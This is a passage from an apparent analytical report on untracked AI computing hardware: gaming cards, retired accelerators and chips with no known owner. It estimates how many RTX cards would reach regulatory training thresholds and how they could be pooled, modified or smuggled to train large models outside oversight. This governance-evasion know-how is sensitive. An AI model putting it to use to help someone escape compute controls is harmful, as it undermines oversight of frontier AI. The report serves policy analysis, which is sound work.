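Owners sell or scrap some chips that still work. Epoch AI reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release, and assumes that prices fall by 30% a year. If that pace held for five years, an A100 that cost $12,000 would sell for about $2,000, or $6,400 per H100-equivalent, compared with $25,000 for a new H100. Strong demand for AI chips may have kept actual prices well above that. Epoch AI also calculates that if data centers keep a GPU for three years before selling it, second-hand chips make up less than a twelfth of the total at any time. Epoch AI does not count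 working chips that owners scrap, and these could be a large part of the oldest stock, since an old chip uses much more electricity than a new one for the same amount of computing.

The gaps in the data for other makers are smaller. Epoch AI's figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, but it believes these companies made up less than 10% of production before then. Google's early chips are missing too, but Google kept them for itself.

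### Newer accelerators with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how much hardware might be hidden. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to other owners.

These numbers are H100-equivalents, although the paper calls them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. That implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, which matches the paper's 20 million "chips". The Chinese figure confirms the unit, because the chips that Epoch AI assigns to the Chinese market add up to 1.09 million H100-equivalents but about 3 million physical chips, many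 of them slow. The distinction matters to anyone searching for the hardware, because a million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s or nearly 7 million of the H20s that it designed for China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower first count for the end of 2025, at just over 15 million. That count included Nvidia's sales only up to late October. It could be confused with the 15.7 million traced H100-equivalents, but the similarity is a coincidence.

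Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the largest cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers as a group, and puts everyone else under "Other", including smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, ordinary businesses and research laboratories. An owner that isn't listed separately is not necessarily hiding anything. Epoch AI has a confident estimate of what Tesla owns, for example, but puts it under "Other" in its charts to keep them simple.

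Some of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents can be assigned to known owners. The cloud company CoreWeave has 850 megawatts of active data centers, according to Epoch AI. If they have as much computing power per megawatt as Amazon's New Carlisle campus, they hold about 540,000 H100-equivalents. National AI projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, or about 1.3 million H100-equivalents if they bought the usual mix of chips. The two groups overlap, so at least 1.5 million remains for everyone else, including dozens of smaller cloud companies.

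That remainder probably includes smuggled chips. Nvidia sold them before they reached China, so the world total should already include them, and adding Epoch AI's estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million would count them twice. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That figure is consistent with both the arithmetic and the smuggling estimate.

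The Chinese figure depends heavily on what is counted. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* relays a slightly later Epoch AI estimate of 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, because it adds smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. An inspector would know who owns the rented chips but might not know who uses them.

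The 20.2 million also includes accelerators in clusters too small to register, but no public data break the total down by cluster size. Most of these accelerators are probably counted under "Other", in businesses and universities with a few servers each.

### Low, central and high estimates

The table combines the estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. For chips without a known owner, the low figure is the bottom of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the central figure is Koopmanschap and Barten's 1 million, and the high figure is their full 4.5 million. The last two columns compare the central estimate with Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million and with New Carlisle, one of the largest single sites, at about 700,000.

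| Hardware | Low | Central | High | Share of world AI stock | Multiple of New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gaming cards | 3.0 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 26% | 7.6 |
| – of which with 24 GB or more | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2% | 0.7 |
| Accelerators sold before 2022 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Newer accelerators, owner unknown | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 5% | 1.4 |
| Total | 3.3 | 6.5 | 19.1 | 32% | 9.3 |

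Estimates of untracked computing power range from 16% to 95% of the world's stock of AI computing power, so a single figure is not very useful. The high estimate is hard to believe because it uses a performance rating that training rarely reaches and counts CoreWeave's data centers as untracked.

The estimate depends most on which performance rating is used for gaming cards. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit totals doubles the central estimate for gaming cards and adds 5.3 million H100-equivalents, more than everything else in the central case combined. The choice of which owners count as unknown changes the estimate by up to about 4 million. Raising the number of gaming cards from 120 to 200 million increases their total from 4.2 to 7.1 million. The lifespan of old accelerators, though much debated, changes the estimate by less than half a million.

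Koopmanschap and Barten treat their figure of one million as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster that someone could be hiding, but this bound applies only to the accelerators they study. If gaming cards are included, the rated computing power outside any record is several times larger, although nearly all of it is in cards that their owners use to play games.

### How much of it someone could use

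Nobody could buy the whole stock of 5.3 million H100-equivalents, only what shops and current owners are willing to sell. By Peddie's figures, boards worth $8.8 billion shipped in the third quarter of 2025, at an average of about $730 each. Buying 5% of a year's worldwide supply would mean buying 2 million cards for around $1.5 billion. Their rated speed would be some 90,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the stock, and card makers would find a purchase of that size hard to miss.

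A buyer who chose only RTX 5090s would need far fewer cards. About 184,000 of them would match the 39,000 H100s that could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly a quarter of all RTX 5090s in use, if they make up half a percent of the Steam survey. About 18,400 would be enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold that Anthropic recommends, in the same time. They would cost $37 million at the launch price of $1,999 each, though prices have been higher during the shortage. Both counts optimistically assume that the cards lose no more speed in real training than H100s do.

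The other way to use gaming cards is to leave them with their owners and ask for computing time. The total then depends on how many people take part and how long their computers are on. If one owner in a hundred joined and ran the card for eight hours a day, their 1.5 million cards would deliver as much as 18,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. The volunteer project Folding@home is the best guide to whether one in a hundred is realistic.

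Old accelerators are easier to obtain than their small total suggests, since data centers replace them in bulk and resell them. A single sale can include thousands of identical chips with their servers. Newer accelerators are harder to obtain than their large total suggests, because almost all of them are already in use and a buyer would have to outbid AI companies for them. A government could instead take over those within its borders.

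Epoch AI's figures count deliveries, so even the new accelerators they include are not all running. Installing chips can take weeks or months, and more than a fifth of the 20.2 million total shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents that quarter, or 65.5% of the total for the makers that Voronoi's *Ranked* includes, which implies about 4.5 million for all of them together.

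### A falling share of a growing total

The world's stock of accelerators has grown a lot since the end of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the world's stock would reach about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The 2.6-fold annual growth reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives almost the same total.

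The total could be higher still. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites came to about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of all deployed AI computing power, which implies 44 million worldwide by then. However, the 12 million includes sites under construction, so it may not cover the same sites as the 27%. Fifty million is a cautious estimate for December 2026.

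Gaming cards probably hold around 6 million H100-equivalents now, even allowing for new cards that are faster than the ones they replace, so their share of the total has fallen from 26% to about 12% in a year. On the five-year assumption, the accelerators from before 2022 are down to about 130,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of one percent. All A100s and older accelerators together, including the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023, make up less than 1%.

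Chips without a known owner are the exception, because new hardware keeps joining that group. The evidence on the group's share is mixed. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that the five largest US cloud and internet companies raised their share of the world's AI computing power from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which leaves a smaller share for everyone else. But Nvidia said its other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026. If the group's share stayed at 5%, it would now amount to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and all untracked hardware would be about 17% of the world's stock, down from 32%.

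The untracked hardware has grown from about 6.5 to 8.6 million H100-equivalents even as its share fell. This makes the falling share less reassuring, because a training run needs a certain amount of computation however many chips other people own. Gaming cards made up more than 80% of the untracked hardware a year ago and make up about 70% now. Most of the growth came from modern accelerators that can train a large model without special effort.

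## Converting a card's rated speed into training work

The figure of 5.3 million H100-equivalents for the world's gaming cards comes from adding up their rated speeds, as if millions of small cards were one large machine. To train a model together, each card has to hold its part of the model in memory, in a number format that its circuits support, and exchange results with other cards.

### What fits in a card's memory

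Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. In ordinary mixed-precision training, the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but keeps some values in 32 bits. Each parameter then takes up about 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the correction;
- 4 bytes for a more exact copy of the parameter, so that very small corrections still add up;
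- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients, which the optimizer uses to set the size of each step.

*LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025), which describes training software of the same name written for gaming cards, gives the same 8 bytes for AdamW, a widely used optimizer. Dividing a card's memory by 16 bytes gives the number of parameters in the largest model it can hold.

| Card | Memory (GB) | Largest model (billion parameters) | Cards needed to hold 70 billion parameters |
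|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 | 8 | 0.5 | 140 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 1.5 | 47 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 2 | 35 |
| A100 or H100 | 80 | 5 | 14 |

Real limits are lower because the card must also store activations, the intermediate results needed again to calculate the gradients. *Quartet II* (2026), a paper on training in 4-bit arithmetic, reached the limit of an RTX 5090 at 1.1 billion parameters, even with the exact copy cut to 16 bits.

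Software can reduce how much of the card's memory training needs. Schultheis and Alistarh store the running averages and the parameter copy in 16 bits, which lowers the total to about 8 bytes per parameter. They also discard many activations and recalculate them when needed, which can increase the arithmetic by up to a third. They move whatever still doesn't fit on the card to the computer's main memory. Together, these methods let a 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card, train a model with 7 billion parameters, but the computer then needs about 54 gigabytes of main memory, more than most gaming computers have.

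An RTX 4090 reads its own memory at about 1,000 gigabytes per second but receives data from the computer's main memory at 32 at most. LLMQ avoids much of the resulting delay by fetching the model's next layer while the card works on the current one. In 16-bit arithmetic, one RTX 4090 reached 81% of its rated speed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 59% at 14 billion. The largest model is more than nine times the size the card could hold at 16 bytes per parameter, but the card's speed was only about a quarter lower than on the smallest.

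The other remedy is to split the model. Four RTX 4090s in one computer trained the 14-billion-parameter model at 5,200 tokens per second, four times the speed of a single card, and could also train a 32-billion-parameter model. This depended on custom code for moving data. With Nvidia's standard communication library, the same four cards reached only 2,900 tokens per second.

Larger servers can train larger models. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) describes tests on a server with eight RTX 4090s and 800 gigabytes of main memory. The models tested included one with 32 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model takes up 512 gigabytes, which fits in the server's main memory but not in the 192 gigabytes on its cards. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1,120 gigabytes, so most owners would have to spread it over several machines.

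### Memory speed and number formats

A chip also has to read data from its memory fast enough to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Dividing its rated speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads if it is to run at full speed. A chip with a lower number is easier to keep busy. The table uses ratings for multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results in 32-bit totals, and its last three columns show which formats each chip can multiply at high speed.

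| Chip | Rated speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 139 | no | no | no |
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 2.0 | 156 | yes | no | no |
| H100 | 989 | 3.3 | 300 | yes | yes | no |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 1.0 | 164 | yes | yes | no |
| RTX 5090 | 210 | 1.8 | 117 | yes | yes | yes |

Gaming cards have less memory bandwidth than the H100, which IAPS gives as one of the two main reasons they train more slowly. But they have more bandwidth for each unit of computing speed, which helps explain why they often reach a higher share of their rated speed.

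Slow memory can hold back a chip even when the chip has plenty of memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI, has 128 gigabytes of memory but a bandwidth of only 0.3 terabytes per second. In Schultheis and Alistarh's 8-bit tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 47% of its rated speed, while the RTX 4090 reached 61%. They think power limits probably also contributed.

FP16, the older 16-bit format, covers a narrow range of sizes, so very small gradients can turn into zero. BF16 also uses 16 bits but gives up some precision for a much wider range. According to ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, the V100's AI circuits handle only FP16. This makes training more delicate but doesn't prevent it. To keep small gradients from turning into zero, the program multiplies the error by a large factor before it calculates the gradients, then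 divides the factor out. OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on V100s. On the A100, BF16 runs at the same speed as FP16, according to Nvidia's description of the chip.

FP8 should double the speed, but part of the work stays in 16 bits and converting numbers takes time. Schultheis and Alistarh measured a gain of 59% on an RTX 4090 with a 7-billion-parameter model. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter language model on RTX 5090s at Tsinghua University, and reports a gain of 36% at a similar model size, or 34% after allowing for a slight loss of quality. An A100 gets none of this gain.

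FP4 could bring larger gains, since the RTX 5090 is rated at 1,676 trillion operations per second in FP4, eight times its BF16 rating. In the *Quartet II* tests, a single card went from 28,000 to 52,000 tokens per second, a gain of 85%. The program spent about 60% of its time on operations that the method leaves in other formats, and this share should shrink for larger models. If 4-bit training becomes routine, it will greatly speed up training on the newest gaming cards but not at all on A100s or RTX 4090s.

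### Limits that Nvidia sets on gaming cards

Some of the gap between gaming cards and accelerators comes from Nvidia's product choices. Luo and colleagues write that the RTX 5090's half speed with 32-bit totals is an artificial limit, and the specifications support them. Nvidia sells the same chip in a professional card, the RTX PRO 6000, which is rated at 504 trillion FLOP/s with either 16-bit or 32-bit totals. The RTX 5090 is rated at 419 trillion with 16-bit totals and 210 trillion with 32-bit totals. The professional card's extra cores and higher clock speed explain its lead with 16-bit totals, but not the gaming card's drop with 32-bit totals. Nvidia does not limit the RTX 5090's FP4 speed in this way.

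Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about how far the limit extends. Its 2022 description of the RTX 4090 gives 661 trillion FLOP/s for FP8 with 32-bit totals, but its 2025 description of the RTX 5090 lists the RTX 4090 at 330 trillion. Schultheis and Alistarh's utilization figures match the lower rating, so an analyst who relied on the 2022 document would overstate the card's 8-bit speed by a factor of two.

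Gaming cards also lack fast direct links. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs through Nvidia's NVLink, and even a V100 can exchange 300, but an RTX 4090 is limited to 64 through an ordinary expansion slot. Nvidia's driver blocks direct transfers between gaming cards, so data has to pass through main memory. After Luo and colleagues modified the driver, one-way transfers sped up from 31.5 to 56 gigabytes per second. They still avoided splitting individual layers across cards, because that would have required constant communication.

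A stray electrical fault can also flip a bit in memory and corrupt a calculation without warning. Accelerators have error correction, which finds and repairs most such faults. Nvidia (2019) lists it for the V100, and the 2022 document lists it for the A40 and L40 datacenter cards but not for the gaming cards.

Luo and colleagues' run shows that gaming cards can finish a substantial job anyway. They used 24 cards for ten days and then 96 for a week, and their best model came close to the quality of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. But the run totaled only 2.6 card-years, too little to show much about failure rates. Meta recorded one failure per GPU every nine years while training Llama 3.1. At that rate, a run of this size would have 0.3 failures on average, and at ten times that rate it would still have only about three. Datacenter systems can be unreliable too, and *H100 vs GB200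 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) discusses unreliability and downtime in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers.

### The estimate that accelerators are three times faster

In May 2024, IAPS combined these handicaps into a single ratio for a simulation of Chinese buyers stockpiling gaming cards. It estimated that datacenter GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer cards in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035. The ratio is a forecast. IAPS based its view of the performance losses on published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing, and the benchmarks that can test the ratio came later.

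The benchmarks below are from 2025 and 2026, except for older accelerator results included for comparison. Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization for H100s when it trained Llama 3.1. For its first large Llama model, it reported 380 tokens per second on each A100, which works out to 47% utilization. In 2019, Nvidia's researchers sustained 39 trillion FLOP/s on a V100. *Asuka-FM* (2026) adds a test of an image model on an RTX 4090 and an A40, a datacenter card from the A100's generation.

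| Chip | What it trained | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of rated speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 400 | 38–43% | Meta |
| A100 | Llama, 65 billion parameters | 148 | 47% | Meta |
| V100 | Language model on one chip | 39 | about 30% | Nvidia |
| A40 | Image model | 44 | 30% | *Asuka-FM* |
| RTX 4090 | Image model | 84 | 51% | *Asuka-FM* |
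| RTX 4090 | 7 billion parameters, 16-bit | 116 | 71% | Schultheis and Alistarh |
| RTX 4090 | 7 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit | 185 | 61% | Schultheis and Alistarh |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 7 billion parameters, 16-bit | 39 | 79% | Schultheis and Alistarh |
| RTX 5090 | 1.1 billion parameters, 16-bit | 193 | 92% | *Quartet II* |
| RTX 5090, 24 cards | 2 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit | 238 | 73% | Luo and colleagues |
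| RTX 5090, 96 cards | 2 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit | 192 | 59% | Luo and colleagues |

Some of these speeds are calculated from tokens per second, and the A40's share uses its own rating of 150 trillion FLOP/s.

An H100 is thus about 3.4 times as fast as an RTX 4090 in 16-bit training, close to the IAPS figure. Its rated speed is six times as high, but the RTX 4090 reaches a higher share of its rating. However, the H100s ran in a cluster of thousands and lost time waiting for each other, while the RTX 4090 ran alone on a small model. IAPS made its estimate for large models, so the two figures are close partly by chance.

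Other pairs give very different ratios. The RTX 4090 trained the image model almost twice as fast as the A40, whose larger memory didn't help because the job used only 15 gigabytes. An H100 is only about twice as fast as an RTX 5090 in 16-bit training. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which belong to the same generation as the RTX 5090, have about 2.5 times the H100's rated speed. If they also reach 40% of their own rated speed, they train about five times as fast as an RTX 5090. IAPS expected that ratio ten years later.

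The gap in rated speed has widened much faster than the roughly 5% a year that IAPS forecast for training speed. With totals kept in 32 bits, the V100 of 2017 had 2.2 times the rated speed of the best mainstream gaming card of its generation, the RTX 2080 Ti. The ratio was 4.4 for the A100 and RTX 3090, 6 for the H100 and RTX 4090, and about 12 for the Grace Blackwell chips and the RTX 5090. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) links the fast growth of datacenter GPUs' speed and memory to demand from AI.

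A widening gap makes gaming cards less attractive to someone who could get accelerators instead, but it doesn't make an RTX 4090 any slower.

### From rated speed to FLOP per day

The next table converts the 16-bit ratings of three chips into useful training work, with all speeds in trillions of FLOP/s. The utilization figures come from the benchmarks above. The last discount, for time lost to failures and restarts, is based on Meta's report that its Llama 3.1 run spent more than 90% of the time training. The table uses 90% for all three chips because there is little data on gaming cards, though they may lose more time.

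| Step | H100 | A100 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 16-bit rating | 989 | 312 | 330 |
| After the limit on 32-bit totals | 989 (× 1) | 312 (× 1) | 165 (× 0.5) |
| After utilization | 396 (× 0.40) | 147 (× 0.47) | 117 (× 0.71) |
| After lost time | 356 (× 0.90) | 132 (× 0.90) | 106 (× 0.90) |
| Useful FLOP per day (× 86,400 seconds) | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| RTX 4090s needed for the same work | 3.4 | 1.3 | 1 |

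One RTX 4090 would take three years to perform 10²² FLOP, the amount above which the MIRI draft requires approval. To perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 11,000 of these cards, if they worked together as efficiently as one card works alone.

The number of RTX 4090s needed to match an H100 depends on what they train. If the H100 worked alone on a small model and reached 50% of its rated speed, it would do as much work as 4.2 RTX 4090s. With 8-bit arithmetic, the RTX 4090 performs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day, more than an A100 did in Meta's cluster, though the A100 would also do better on a small model. The H100 is also faster with 8-bit arithmetic.

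The table also provides a check on the estimates of untracked hardware. An RTX 4090 counts as 0.33 or 0.17 H100-equivalents, depending on the rating, and its measured work comes to 0.30. The central estimate for gaming cards is based on the lower rating, so it understates what they can do on small models.

The H100-equivalent total for gaming GPUs overstates their capacity to train large models, because about 98% of the cards have less than 24 gigabytes of memory. An owner could use those cards only by spreading the model over very many of them or relying heavily on main memory. The half a million H100-equivalents in cards with 24 gigabytes or more are a better starting point for estimating whether someone could train a large model, provided the links between the cards are adequate. Old accelerators don't need this correction for memory, but a V100 that sustains 39 trillion FLOP/s does only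 a tenth of an H100's work.

### Why Nvidia might widen or narrow the gap

Nvidia charges much more per unit of computing speed for accelerators than for gaming cards. Schultheis and Alistarh list an H100 at $30,000 and an RTX 4090 at $2,000, so the H100 costs 15 times as much for six times the rated speed. Luo and colleagues calculate that an RTX 5090 provides 2.7 times as much 16-bit computing per dollar as a rented H200. Their comparison somewhat favors the gaming card because they used the cost of their own hardware and electricity for the 5090 but a market rental price for the H200, though some private providers told them they rent out gaming cards at prices similar to that cost.

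If gaming cards were as convenient for large models, they would compete with Nvidia's most profitable products, so Nvidia has a reason to keep the speed limit, the blocked transfers and the license terms that forbid data center use. Nvidia also separates the products by memory. Its top gaming cards went from 24 gigabytes in the RTX 3090 and 4090 to 32 in the RTX 5090, while the professional cards built on the same chips went from 48 to 96. IAPS cites news reports that Chinese workshops fit gaming cards with larger memory chips, so the memory limit is not completely secure either.

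Export law also gives Nvidia a reason to limit the speed of its fastest gaming cards. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China (updated)* reports that the RTX 4090D, a slower version for the Chinese market, could still be sold there because it falls under the performance limit of 4,800. That limit applies to a card's highest rating, so halving its speed only for calculations that keep 32-bit totals doesn't lower its export score.

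But gaming cards need fast AI circuits, because games increasingly use neural networks to draw their scenes. Nvidia describes one feature of the RTX 5090's generation that trains tiny networks on the player's computer during the game. IAPS also points out that Nvidia might make gaming cards better at AI if they became its only way to sell to China's AI companies.

IAPS asks chip makers to widen the gap so that regulators can tell the two kinds of product apart. A wider gap would also help the proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which suggests building enforceable rules into specialized AI chips but leaving personal devices alone. Small clusters of the controlled chips could still run anything, up to roughly the computing power that malicious actors could get from consumer chips anyway, so faster gaming cards would raise that allowance.

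## Gathering and linking many cards in one building

The simplest way to pool untracked cards is to put eight in each server and network the servers together in one hall. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which later founded the AI company DeepSeek, did this with ordinary A100 cards in 2021. Chinese workshops now rebuild gaming cards to fit into servers. How well such a hall trains a large model depends mostly on how its owner divides the work among the cards, because some methods need fast chip-to-chip links that gaming cards lack.

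### Dividing a training run between cards

Data parallelism gives every card a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After each step, the cards average their gradients so the copies stay identical. The amount of data each card sends per step depends on the size of the model, not on how much text the card processes.

Pipeline parallelism puts the first few layers of the model on one card, the next few on another, and so on. Each card passes its results to the next and later gets gradients back, so little data crosses each link.

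Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the cards, so each card calculates part of the layer's output. The cards have to combine their parts before any of them can continue, and in the usual design they do this four times per layer.

The table shows the traffic for a model with 13 billion parameters in 40 layers, trained on eight RTX 4090s in steps of 500,000 tokens. If each GPU runs at the 117 trillion FLOP/s it reaches on its own, the arithmetic takes 42 seconds per step. A server's expansion slot (PCIe) carries at most 32 gigabytes per second to an RTX 4090. A 200-gigabit network card carries 25 gigabytes per second, or about 3 for each of eight GPUs sharing it.

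| Method | Data each card sends per step (GB) | Time through a server slot (seconds) | Time through a shared network card (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 46 | 1.4 | 15 |
| Pipeline parallelism | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Tensor parallelism | 1,430 | 45 | 460 |

With tensor parallelism, the cards would spend more time exchanging data than calculating, even if the slots always ran at full speed. H100s could exchange the same data over NVLink in about 3 seconds. With data and pipeline parallelism, the cards can send much of their data while they calculate, so the transfers add less time.

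Plain data parallelism also fails here because each card must hold a full copy of the model, which takes up 208 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and an RTX 4090 holds 24. Software can spread a single copy over all the cards and have each card fetch every layer just before using it, but the cards then fetch the whole model again for each small portion of text. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* cites an earlier measurement in which servers with gaming cards that worked this way spent about 70% of their training time on communication.

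That leaves pipelines, whose main cost is idle time. The last card has nothing to do until the first pieces of text reach it, and it runs out of work again at the end of the step, while the last gradients travel back to the first card. The first card waits in the middle of the step, until gradients start to come back. If a pipeline has S cards and processes M pieces of text per step, each card is idle for this share of the time:

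(S − 1) / (M + S − 1)

Eight cards are idle 47% of the time when they process eight pieces of text, and 10% of the time when they process 64. Layers that take longer than others add further delays.

RoundPipe, the software the paper introduces, keeps the model in the server's main memory and lets any card calculate any layer, so a free card can take the next piece of work. On eight RTX 4090s, it trained models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters 1.5 to 2.2 times as fast as the best existing software. It also ran at least 76% as fast on those cards as existing software did on eight A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market that has NVLink. The gaming server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16, so the same training cost less than 40% as much on the gaming cards.

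All of those tests used a single server. The paper proposes two ways to extend the method to many servers, but reports no tests of them.

There is less evidence on links between servers. *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes training a model on 256 H100s in a cluster with 25-gigabit Ethernet, a common type of data center network. But the model had only 350 million parameters, so its gradients were 0.7 gigabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model. Luo and colleagues connected their RTX 5090 servers with 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a network built for supercomputers. Even so, the speed per card fell by 19% when they went from 24 to 96 cards.

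### DeepSeek's cluster of ordinary A100 cards

The best evidence on a large hall is *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), which describes DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. Nvidia sold the A100 both as a card for ordinary PCIe slots and as a module for servers such as its own DGX, where NVLink connects all eight chips. High-Flyer chose the PCIe cards. In 2021 most models had fewer than a billion parameters, and a single network card per server could handle their traffic.

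| | DeepSeek's cluster | Equivalent DGX cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Measured 16-bit speed per GPU (trillion FLOP/s) | 220 | 263 |
| Power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Relative price of the whole cluster | 50 | 100 |

Software made up for much of the missing hardware. Nvidia's standard communication library moved gradients between servers at 1.6 to 4.8 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a replacement that uses each server's main processor to add up the gradients from all eight GPUs, then sends only the sum over the network. It reached 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second and left the GPUs free to calculate.

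As language models grew, DeepSeek added NVLink bridges to connect the cards in pairs, so that each pair could use tensor parallelism. The main language model test used a four-card pipeline to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Each training step took 64.1 seconds on 64 GPUs and 9.7 seconds on 512. An and colleagues report an efficiency of 91%, but these times give 82%, since perfect scaling would have cut the step to 8.0 seconds. Each of the 512 GPUs sustained about 130 trillion FLOP/s, or 42% of its rated speed, compared with 47% in Meta's A100 cluster.

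Efficiency varied more for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The subnetworks sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to move between them. Efficiency was 93% on 320 GPUs and 76% on 640. The 640-GPU test was the paper's largest for a language model, so the paper doesn't show that all 10,000 GPUs could train one model well. The network's two halves are also joined by only a few links.

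The cluster took a lot of work to run. Several dozen developers wrote its software, which saved the state of each training run every five minutes and tested every server once a week. The A100's error correction missed some memory errors, which spoiled training runs. An owner of gaming cards would need to check for errors at least as carefully.

Mixture-of-experts models have become common since 2021, and An and colleagues plan to give each GPU its own network card in their next cluster, as Nvidia's newer systems do, which would give up a large part of the original saving. The existing cluster is also now small by frontier standards. Its 10,000 A100s have a combined rating of about 3,200 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra used roughly 80 times as much.

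Other changes make the design easier to copy. Data centers are retiring A100s. A newcomer would also have less software to write, because DeepSeek has published the job scheduler for its cluster and RoundPipe is free to download.

### Reconditioned gaming cards in China

A gaming card is awkward to put in a server because its cooler is often three or four slots wide and blows hot air around inside the case. Workshops move the chip to a narrower board with a blower, a fan that pushes air out at one end, so that eight cards fit side by side. Some also add memory.

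In 2024, IAPS cited reports of both practices and of resellers stockpiling the cards. For *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), the hardware news team GamersNexus traveled through Asia, saw some of this work firsthand, and interviewed middlemen, users and repair shops that salvage chips from dead boards and modify cards by hand.

By September 2026, sellers in China offered an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory, three times the usual amount, for about $3,900. *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае* (Dexter, 2026) lists it alongside a 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 and a 32-gigabyte RTX 5080. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*, the price was 65% of what an unmodified card cost. That is suspiciously low, and an online listing doesn't prove that anyone received a card.

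If the modified cards work as advertised, their extra memory would make large models much easier to train. Twelve of them could hold a 70-billion-parameter model in training, compared with 35 ordinary RTX 5090s. They would also count for more under a rule that includes memory, such as the MIRI draft, where 14 modified cards would exceed the cluster limit, compared with 40 ordinary ones. But the extra memory would not improve the links between cards, so tensor parallelism would remain impractical.

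In October 2026 a leaked video appeared to show workers removing chips and memory from RTX 5090s and fitting them to server boards. Reports disagree widely on how many cards are converted. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) relays an estimate, based on that footage, of thousands a day. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) also describes mass conversion, while Nguyễn (2026), in *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip*, reports hundreds of cards in all.

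Two thousand cards a day would be 730,000 a year, about as many RTX 5090s as the Steam survey suggests were in use. Workshops could hardly keep that up, especially as Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the card. The video is good evidence that factories convert the cards on production lines, but a few minutes of footage can't establish a yearly total.

Prices show strong demand, though the memory shortage has also pushed them up. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reports that the cheapest American listings were above $5,000 in September, two and a half times the launch price. By late October, cards from Nvidia's partners started at $8,500, according to Fox and Lion.

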